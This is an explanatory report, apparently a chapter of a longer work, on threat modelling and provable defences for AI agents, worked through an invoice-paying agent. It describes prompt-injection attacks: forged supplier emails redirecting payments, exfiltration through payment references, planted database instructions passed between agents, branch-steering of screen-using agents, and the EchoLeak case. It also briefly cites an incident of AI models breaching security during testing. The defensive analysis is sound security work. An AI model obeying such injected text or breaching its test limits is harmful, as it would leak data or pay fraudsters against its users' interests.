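The company can't test its invoice agent against every possible attack, so someone has to decide which attacks matter in its own system. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, summarise threat modelling with four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Analysts have long had methods for answering the first three, but there is much less research on whether the answers are any good. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, note that few studies look at how threat modelling works in practice.

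### Drawing the invoice agent

The analysts begin with a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters the system, where it goes and where it leaves. For an invoice agent with a supplier register and an approving clerk, the diagram could have 14 elements:

- three external entities (people or organisations outside the software): whoever sends the email, the clerk and the bank
- two processes: the agent, and the payment gateway that carries out its orders
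- two data stores: the invoice database and the supplier register
- seven data flows: emails and invoice records going to the agent, payment orders going from the agent to the gateway, account details going from the register to the gateway, approval requests going to the clerk, the clerk's answers coming back, and payments going to the bank

The analysts then mark the trust boundaries, where email enters the agent and where the agent's payment orders reach the gateway. The diagram has no arrow from the agent to the supplier register because the agent cannot edit the register. If a developer later gives the agent a tool for updating suppliers' details, the analysts must add that arrow, because a hostile email could then cause the agent to change the record that protects the payments.

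The analysts also write down their assumptions, for example that only the accounts department can edit the register. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of one system. People used them mainly to exclude threats from further analysis. This saves time, but if the invoice agent's analysts assume the register is correct, they won't ask how a fraudster might get into it.

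### Listing threats with STRIDE

STRIDE takes its name from the initials of its six categories. The table gives one example of each for the invoice agent, with a control and the residual risk.

| Category | Threat to the invoice agent | Control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A stranger writes as a supplier and announces new bank details | The gateway pays only accounts in the supplier register | The employee who maintains the register believes the same story |
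| Tampering: changing data without permission | Someone raises the amount on a stored invoice | The gateway compares the invoice with the purchase order | An employee can edit both records |
| Repudiation: denying an action afterwards | The clerk denies having approved a payment | The system logs approvals where the clerk cannot edit them | Someone else used the clerk's account |
| Information disclosure: revealing private data | A hostile email makes the agent copy database contents into a payment's reference line | The gateway accepts only invoice numbers there | A false invoice number can still carry a few characters |
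| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | Thousands of fake invoices delay the real ones | The mail server limits messages per sender | The attacker uses many addresses |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Hostile text makes the agent issue a payment order that the sender has no right to issue | A clerk approves payments above a set sum | Smaller payments go through without a clerk |

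*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, gives the usual scheme for which categories apply to which elements. Analysts check external entities for spoofing and repudiation; data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes for all six categories. For the invoice agent, this makes 6 + 21 + 6 + 12 = 45 combinations of element and category, and the analysts consult a checklist of typical threats for each one.

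Prompt injection has no category of its own. A forged notice, for example, is both spoofing, because the sender poses as a supplier, and elevation of privilege, because it triggers a payment the sender could not order. Either label works as long as the threat is listed, but the lists are harder to compare if two teams choose different labels.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts the STRIDE categories to generative AI. For example, tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and repudiation becomes the loss of records that link an output to its sources. Its case study sent 50 hostile prompts, three times each, to a chatbot based on the small model Llama-3-8b. This tests how well the chatbot resists attack, so it cannot show whether analysts find more threats with the new categories than with the old ones.

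### An attack tree for a fraudulent payment

STRIDE produces a list of separate threats. An attack tree starts from one thing the attacker wants and works backwards through the steps needed to get it. A short tree for the invoice agent could look like this:

- Goal: a fraudster receives the company's money (either route is enough)
  - The company pays a real invoice into the fraudster's account (both steps needed)
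    - The agent believes a forged notice of new bank details
    - The gateway accepts the new account
  - The company pays a false invoice (all three steps needed)
    - The fraudster controls an account in the supplier register
    - The agent accepts the false invoice
    - The sum is below the clerk's limit, or the clerk approves it

Analysts can assign a cost to each step in the tree. They sum the costs of the steps in a route, and when the attacker can choose between routes, they take the cheapest. Suppose a convincing email costs the fraudster $10 and control of a registered supplier's account costs $3,000. If the gateway accepts any account, the cheapest theft costs $10. If it accepts only accounts in the register, the fraudster could deceive the employee who maintains the register, perhaps for another $500. The forged notice route then costs $510, and the false invoice route costs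 $3,010.

Based on the tree, the company should next improve how that employee checks changes, for instance by phoning suppliers on a number already on file. The dollar figures are guesses, but the same route is still cheaper even if the $500 is wrong by a factor of five.

Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment in which 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with written descriptions of misuse. The experimenters did not assess whether the threats were correct.

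### What MAESTRO and OWASP's guides add

A data flow diagram shows the agent as one process, although the model, its memory and the software around it can fail in different ways. Huang's MAESTRO framework divides an agent system into seven layers, and analysts look for threats within each layer and between layers.

| Layer | Possible threat to the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | A new version of the model obeys hostile emails more often |
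| Data operations | A false memory entry supplies the wrong bank details |
| Agent frameworks | A faulty software library sends a payment order twice |
| Deployment and infrastructure | An intruder on the server steals the agent's password for the bank |
| Evaluation and observability | Monitoring ignores small payments, so nobody notices repeated theft |
| Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers | Someone sets the clerk's approval limit too high |
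| Agent ecosystem | A supplier's agent poses as another supplier's agent |

The layers help analysts remember to examine parts that a simple diagram may omit, such as monitoring. They don't show how likely a threat is, and an experienced analyst might find all seven examples without them.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, has published guides to threats specific to agents. Its 2025 guide to agentic threats and mitigations lists 15 threats, including poisoned memory, misuse of tools and sending human approvers so many requests that they may stop reading them. A companion guide to multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO's layers to organise the analysis.

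Huang and Habler used MAESTRO to analyse Google's A2A protocol, concentrating on how agents identify themselves and authenticate one another, and on whether tasks arrive unaltered. One concern was the agent card, a document in which an agent states its identity, address and abilities. If a fraudster published a false card for a supplier's agent, the company's agent might send invoice queries to the fraudster. Huang and Habler recommended protections for these weak points.

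### A larger analysis, with some checks

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, applied MAESTRO to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, signed digital documents that authorise a purchase and its payment. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the mandate since it was signed. But a false product description or a hostile message may have misled the agent before then, so the mandate authorises something the user never wanted.

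The researchers divided a transaction into five phases and described five ways of deploying the protocol. They listed 48 threats, eight of which scored "high" on OWASP's numerical scale in at least one type of deployment. Whether a threat was present and how severe it was depended on the deployment, for example on whether several agents shared the same tools, so a single score for the protocol would hide these differences.

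To check their list, the researchers gave descriptions of the five deployments to STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to generate threats from the STRIDE categories. It produced 124 threats, all of which matched something already on the list. They fully matched 19 of the 48 entries, partly matched 13 and missed 16. The tool did best on threats involving an agent's authority, missing one of nine, and worst on accountability, missing four of seven.

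The researchers used a language model to propose the matches and checked the positive ones by hand. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 missed entries and, after resolving one disagreement, judged them all to be valid threats, distinct from the matched ones.

This comparison does not show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE. A research team put far more effort into its own list than went into the tool's five automatic runs, one per deployment, and some of the additional threats may come from that effort. The tool also received the researchers' description of the protocol's phases and security properties, which may have increased the overlap. Since the team's list served as the standard, the results would not include a threat that both the team and the tool missed.

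### How many threats people find

Studies of ordinary software give a better idea of what analysts miss. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students in three successive years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams used STRIDE to analyse an online newspaper publishing system. They had about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's catalogue of typical threats, and they started in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home. Two of the researchers then judged the threats the teams reported. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had added controls on who could log in and what each user could do.

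*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) describes a controlled experiment with 110 master's students in 27 teams. The teams had one four-hour lab session to analyse a system that monitors homes through sensors. Fourteen teams examined each element of the diagram separately, as in the 45 combinations for the invoice agent. The other 13 examined interactions between elements, such as a sensor sending data to a hub.

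| Study | Correct threats per hour | Reported threats that were correct | Existing threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 1.8 per person | 81% | 64% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 0.5 per person | 76% | 69% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by element | 4.35 per team | 60% | 38% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 3.27 per team | 60% | 51% |

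The rates in the first column have different units. The teams in the 2018 experiment had about four members each, so 4.35 threats per team-hour is roughly 1.1 per person-hour. The figure of 1.8 also excludes the time the students spent writing up the threats, and falls to 0.9 with that time included.

In the 2018 experiment, only the difference in missed threats between the two methods was statistically significant overall. The table does not show whether the 2018 students were more thorough than the earlier ones, because the two studies used different systems, time limits and ways of counting missed threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) warns against comparing them directly.

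The teams' results also differed greatly. Three of the teams observed by Scandariato and colleagues chose the part of the publishing system that readers and advertisers use. One found 15 correct threats and missed 45, another found 38 and missed 22, and the third found 53 and missed two. Depending on which of these teams it hired, a company could have received a quarter of the full list or almost all of it. Across all ten teams, those that spent more hours did not reliably find more correct threats.

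The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed. This matters because a finished threat model does not show which threats are missing.

Professionals might do better than students, although these students had received more training than most of Microsoft's own practitioners reportedly get. But the figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue, applied to the system, and did not appear in the team's report. Under the same scoring, a team assessing the invoice agent could get 100% without mentioning prompt injection if the catalogue was written before language models.

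The studies contain some evidence that the work is worthwhile. In the third year, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed that the system could recognise its users, but after using STRIDE they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, protected transmission of login details and sessions that expire. The teams had no comparison group, so the extra time with the system could explain part of the improvement.

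There is less evidence from professionals. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied 15 people at two automotive organisations. In each organisation, one team used ordinary STRIDE, and another used a version that starts with the assets and follows whole scenarios. Both methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the second produced twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect. The result is suggestive at best because there were only four teams, but it supports Microsoft's advice to start with the assets.

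### Where analysts agree and disagree

Analysts seem to agree more when judging threats already listed than when deciding which threats to list. The two researchers who judged the students' 260 reported threats initially disagreed on fewer than 4% of them.

Aviv and colleagues also tested whether raters agree on severity. Eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 threats from the AP2 analysis, using detailed instructions. Their severity bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure, equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

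The raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the band from the answers. Experts who rank things by overall judgment can differ much more. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts assessed the same scenario, and one item received all ten possible ranks. The group as a whole showed some agreement, but a company that asked only one of those experts could have received almost any answer.

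High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct. All eight AP2 raters could follow the same instructions and underestimate the same threat. They also received the threats already identified, so the test did not measure whether they would have found them themselves.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can list threats much faster than students can. Tests so far have given different results on how good those threats are, partly because the tests use different standards.

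In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used deliberately built-in security flaws as the standard instead of expert opinion. Their two test applications contained 70 such flaws. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses GPT-5 to suggest threats from diagrams and descriptions. In its best set-up, the threats it suggested covered 65 of the 70 flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's older, rule-based tool.

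One of the applications was a bank with an AI customer-support system. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the support system, and the best version of ThreMoLIA found all ten. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring accuracy on an AI agent, but the system answers customers' questions inside a practice application, and most of the 70 flaws are ordinary.

The figure of 65 combines two set-ups with different amounts of documentation. With only the basic description, ThreMoLIA covered 53 flaws, still far more than Microsoft's tool. Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, because a threat without a matching flaw may still be a valid concern. That is reasonable, but it lets a tool improve its score by producing a longer list. The two public applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but the model might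 still recognise their design.

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novice and expert analysts on two systems that identify people by their physical features. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the analysts', but the tools performed poorly overall and did worst on the threats that experts had found. The experts may have missed some threats, so a tool could lose points for differing from them even when it had found a new threat.

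Two other studies gave models the simpler task of assigning threats to STRIDE's categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tried eight models in 52 configurations and concluded that the gains from larger models were not enough for reliable threat modelling. Training models specifically in telecommunications or security did not consistently help. For the invoice agent, putting a threat in the wrong category would matter less than missing it, unless the company used the category to choose the control.

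None of these studies measures how well a team of analysts, with or without a language model, finds the threats to a working AI agent. The results from ordinary software are the best available guide, but they probably don't transfer exactly. Agents present unfamiliar threats, which may be easier to miss, but a small agent with two tools is simpler than a publishing system.

### 193 threats and 16 frameworks

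A company that wants to start from a published framework has many to choose from. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to the same US government request for information that Google answered, compared 16 frameworks with a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The list has nine categories, including data leakage, poisoned memory and misplaced trust between agents. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall "coverage", at 65.3%, but the US Defense Department's toolkit for responsible generative AI did better for the development and operation of a system.

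The 65.3% is easy to misread because Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. The two statements can both be true only if a percentage means something different in each. Otherwise, the overall figure would be an average of the nine categories, and at least one category would have to reach 65.3% or more.

The scoring method may explain the contradiction. Each framework received a score on a three-point scale for every threat, and Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2. They do not explain in the abstract how the scores become a percentage. If the scale runs from 1 for no coverage to 3 for full coverage, and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, then 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, slightly below the expected minimum.

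Under this formula, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33.3%. One that covered 30% of the threats fully, 36% partly and 34% not at all would score 65.3%. If no coverage counted as 0%, partial coverage as 50% and full coverage as 100%, the same framework would score 48%. The formula is only inferred from the published numbers, but it is reason enough not to quote the result as "OWASP covers 65.3% of the threats".

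The list of threats is also uncertain. A language model generated about 1,700 candidate threats from a description of agent systems thousands of pages long. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the account of the method lists only one reviewer for the first round, a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. One part of the description of agent systems covers NVIDIA's agent software, which may have influenced which threats the model generated.

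Some of the detailed entries overlap. For example, several concern approval screens that hide what a tool does, and a framework with good advice on approvals could earn credit for each of them. A different team might have merged these entries or covered payments in more detail, which could change the ranking of the frameworks.

The list can still be useful for finding ideas. One entry describes a workflow in which five agents turn a single decision into five approval requests, so that a tired reviewer accepts them all. The company could add this to the threat model for its four-agent invoice team even if no benchmark tests it. But the comparison of frameworks scores what each one addresses, not whether a team that follows the framework finds more threats or whether the recommended controls work.

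### Checking a threat model

Because individual teams miss so many threats, a company could ask two teams to analyse the invoice agent separately. Students in the first two years of the course found 36% of the threats on average. If each team did the same and their findings were independent, two teams together would find 1 − 0.64², or 59%, and three would find 74%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because most teams notice the same obvious threats.

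The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 valid threats, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's threats. If it also found about half of all threats, there are about 25 / 0.5 = 50 in total. The teams have found 35 different ones, so about 15 are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. If some threats are easy for everyone to find, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't resolve Herley's objection that nobody can observe that a system is secure.

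Threat counts are a poor way to compare two systems. STRIDE-GPT's 124 threats corresponded to only 32 of the 48 entries in the AP2 list, because different lists divide the same problems more or less finely. An agent with 60 recorded threats may be more dangerous than one with 30, or its analysts may have been more careful. A comparison is more informative if the same analysts examine both systems using the same list of attackers and assets, then compare the risks that remain once controls are in place.

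A threat model also cannot show that its controls work. The analysts may write that the gateway pays only accounts in the supplier register, even though a programmer has left on a test mode that skips this check. A tester can check by sending the gateway a payment order directly, without using the language model, for an account that isn't in the register and seeing whether the gateway refuses it. Other controls need different tests, such as the clerk's approval, which depends on how carefully a person reads the fiftieth request of the day.

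Aviv and colleagues turned their list into such tests by building a scanner. It checks the source code and settings, compares how different parts of the system describe the same transaction, and attacks a temporary copy. On their own test system, the scanner used all three methods and found 14 of the 18 combinations of threat and deployment that it should have detected. Each method found at least one threat that the other two missed, so simulated attacks alone would have overlooked some threats.

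The scanner looks only for threats already on the list, and its performance on real payment systems is unknown because no complete public AP2 deployment existed to test it on. The company could do something similar for the invoice agent on a small scale by writing at least one test for every control in its threat model and repeating the tests after each change. A passed test shows only that the control worked in that case, but for a component as simple as the payment gateway, it may be possible to prove that it never pays an account outside the register.

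## Mathematical models and proofs of agent security

A programmer can examine every path through a program as short as the payment gateway, but not through the language model behind the invoice agent. Such models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so David C advises designers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. Proofs of agent security are about these safeguards, and they assume that an attacker may control any model that reads outsiders' text.

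He also cites a rule, taken from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company cannot order payments, so an agent that has just read the email should not be able to either. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice agent from paying any invoice it had read. Much recent research looks for designs that keep most of this protection and still let the agent do its job.

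### What a proof needs

To prove that text from an email can never determine who receives a payment, the company needs a model of the system's parts and the data that pass between them. It also needs a description of the attacker, who here can write any email but cannot edit the register or the software. Finally, it must state the property and the assumptions precisely.

Let r stand for the trusted inputs (the clerk's request and the supplier register), e for the text of the emails, and P(r, e) for the accounts that receive money. In its strictest form the property is

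P(r, e) = P(r, e′) for every r and every pair of texts e and e′.

Computer scientists call this non-interference. It covers every possible email, including those no tester has thought of. But it is too strict for most useful agents. For example, if the clerk writes "Pay Brown Ltd if they confirm delivery", an email should determine whether Brown Ltd receives money.

A weaker property is that the account number in a payment order never derives from email text. An email could then still trigger or prevent a payment named in the clerk's request, but a forged notice of new bank details could not redirect it.

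### How CaMeL handles a request

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, and its account can be applied to a case where a clerk asks the invoice agent to find Brown Ltd's latest invoice in the inbox and pay it.

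1. A "privileged" model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Brown Ltd's account in the register and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Whatever the program derives from the email keeps the email's label.
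4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile email may mislead the quarantined model, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. The labels protect against a different attack, in which false data enter a legitimate step. If the privileged model had written an unsafe program that copied the account number from the invoice, that number would carry the email's label, and the policy would block the payment.

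The proof of the weaker property tracks the labels through each step. All email text starts with an untrusted label, and the interpreter gives a result that label if any of its inputs had it. Every value derived from an email therefore has the label, however many steps produced it, and the policy blocks any payment order whose recipient has it. This argument does not depend on the email's wording, so it holds for all wordings. It fails if the interpreter drops a label or if a payment can bypass the policy check.

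*CaMeLoT* contains a policy of this kind for bank transfers, which requires both the recipient and the amount to be free of untrusted data. This policy would block the payment to Brown Ltd because the amount comes from the email. The company could take the amount from its purchase order instead, or relax the rule and accept that a false invoice may inflate the sum.

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's creators named its lack of formality as a limitation. *CaMeLoT* adds a check before any tool runs. It converts the privileged model's program into a finite set of states, and a model checker then examines every route through those states for one that breaks a policy. If it finds one, the privileged model receives that route and tries to repair the program. The conversion simplifies loops, which may cause safe programs to be rejected but does not hide possible violations.

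*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further, with a computer-checked proof of a form of non-interference that covers the interpreter itself. The property is probabilistic, which suits models whose answers vary, but it does not account for what an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes.

### Labels that let the agent plan as it goes

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program in advance. In FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the planning model chooses one action at a time. Both designs use information-flow control, a method whose name comes from older work on operating systems and programming languages.

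In FIDES, each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted and has a list of permitted readers. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read an invoice, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. One policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when no untrusted data have influenced the decision. Another allows the agent to send data only to their permitted readers.

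When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to other tools without reading it. If it reads the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the policy refuses payments. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the text with only yes or no. An attacker may be able to force the wrong answer to "Does this email contain an invoice?", but a one-bit answer cannot carry a bank account number.

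Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning secret data never flow directly to a place the attacker can see. The proof does not cover what an attacker infers from timing or from the order of the agent's tool calls. Enforcing non-interference would cover the order of the calls, but would largely prevent the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. The proof also assumes that the language model always gives the same answer to the same input, which deployed models often do not.

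In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks enabled.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

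Weighted by the number of tasks in each suite, the totals are about 82%, 41% and 52%. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore recovers roughly a quarter of the drop caused by the policy checks.

The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES excludes three that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes. The researchers dismissed these after inspecting them. Across all the agents they tested, one reason for dismissing an apparent success was that the policy allowed the action, as with some Slack messages that contained no link. The researchers also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face, so its analysts would have to work out which fields an outsider can reach, as they do in threat modelling.

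### What the protection costs

The policy is supposed to block some of the lost tasks. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but an outsider who can edit such a file should not be able to use it to order a payment. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 worked better with the design and raised completion in the travel suite from 41% to 68%.

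Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that on the same benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. This result may understate CaMeL's performance, because it comes from a competing project that had to adapt CaMeL's code.

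CaMeL creates extra work for developers, who must describe the format of each tool's output in advance because the privileged model writes code to handle that output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added these descriptions before testing CaMeL on teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL still reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The reduction may therefore shrink as models improve.

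Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual practice of comparing a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that can act without restriction, because products such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex ask a person before consequential actions. They counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent finished 24.3%. Information-flow control more than doubled that, to 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with their own design, Prudentia.

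Prudentia gives the planning model the policies so that the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also prompt a person to endorse a whole document as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals, which may tire the clerk less. But a clerk who endorses a hostile email gives its author control over all the actions that follow. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their experiments that the person always recognises an attack, and they leave the design of approval screens to future work.

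### Two simpler rules

A company can apply some of the same reasoning without a special interpreter. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. The invoice agent combines all three because it reads the invoice database, reads emails from strangers, and can send information out in the reference line of a payment.

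The attack fails if any one of these three conditions is removed. Without strangers' emails, the attacker cannot reach the model. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without a channel to the outside, a model that follows the attacker's instructions cannot send the data out. This is true no matter how persuasive the hostile text is, but it is hard to be sure that the channel is closed.

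Willison's rule concerns the theft of data. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete invoices, but cannot send anything out, lacks one of his three conditions, yet an attacker could make it destroy records. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
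- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. The invoice agent needs all three, but the clerk approves only payments above a set sum. The smaller payments comply only if the supplier register counts as a reliable check. Meta's example of an email assistant that may write only to trusted recipients suggests that it could.

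The blog post *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* argues that people underestimate how much Willison's rule restricts what agents can do. It counts invoices as private data and supplier documents as untrusted input, so the rule restricts much ordinary office work. Meta concedes that its own rule will be hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

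Evoke Security (2025), a security company, calls Meta's rule a good start but not enough, and recommends mapping and threat modelling the whole workflow. Meta agrees that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It says developers should also minimise the agent's permissions.

Counting properties session by session can also miss attacks that span sessions if the agent has a memory. The invoice agent could save false bank details in a session in which it cannot pay anyone, then pay from memory in a later session without reading any email. Each session has only two of the properties, but together they complete the fraud. *SPA* (2026) treats this as a flow of information between requests and keeps labels attached to saved data, so the bank details would still be labelled untrusted in the later session.

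### Where the guarantees stop

A guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to three agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. The user asked them to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data, but the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model read the request as its user's instruction and added the email. In the invoice team, the payer could likewise treat the reader's summary as an order.

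The researchers prove that, in any hierarchy of two or more agents, some request can expose this weakness if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can include tool results in the instructions they send one another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The researchers set no policies on the data, so the results cover attacks that add steps to a plan but do not show whether an attacker could alter data such as an amount.

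Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete program in advance, without knowing what the screen would show. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps to the program, but they could make it follow a branch they preferred by misleading the model that reads the screen. For instance, the agent might click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Security policies do little to prevent this because the effect of a click at given coordinates depends on what is on the screen.

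*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that checks the requests the agent sends to websites and tools. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free text inside a valid request.

Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL and FIDES both assume an honest user, an uncompromised planning model and honest tools, so their guarantees don't cover poisoned tool descriptions, to which some models are especially vulnerable. The guarantees also don't cover ordinary mistakes. The planning model can misread the clerk's request and pay the wrong supplier in the register without breaking any policy.

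The software can differ from the model in the proof. In FIDES, the labels come from code that developers write around each tool. If that code marks a supplier's comments as trusted, hostile text in them passes every check. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that mistakes are easy to make where labelled data enter and leave the system. The assumption that the agent has no other route to the bank may also be wrong. Sophos quotes the documentation of the agent program OpenClaw, which says that its sandbox, an isolated environment for running tools, is "not a perfect security boundary". Users must also switch it on themselves.

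None of the 949 attacks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.5, with or without CaMeL, so the test score alone gives no reason to install any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks may have been too weak. The proof for multi-CaMeL adds a reason to expect that new attacks will also fail to add a step to the plan, as long as the software matches the model and the assumptions hold. Neither the score nor the proof shows whether a fraudster could succeed by telephoning the employee in charge of the supplier register.

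## What attacks and incidents in deployed systems show

If a fraudster stole money through the invoice agent, the company would know that theft is possible, but not how likely the next one is. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, and they seldom know either. Suppose researchers hear of two thefts through such agents. If companies report one theft in ten and attackers have sent 10,000 hostile emails, there were 20 thefts and the success rate is 0.2%. If companies report half of all thefts and attackers have sent a million emails, there were 4 thefts and the rate is 0.0004%. Both rates fit the same two reports, though the first is 500 times the second.

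Public incident records rarely include the missing figures. For example, the AI-generated summary of an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), mentions three affected organisations but not the number of test runs.

### EchoLeak, an attack from outside

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could extract company data through Copilot by sending a single email. Microsoft finished a fix in May, and Aim Labs published the flaw in June under the name EchoLeak.

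Reddy and Gujral later wrote out the threat model in *EchoLeak*. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot. The victim is an employee who occasionally uses Copilot and does not have to click on anything. Copilot already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed some external links from its answers, and browser rules that limited which outside sites could supply content.

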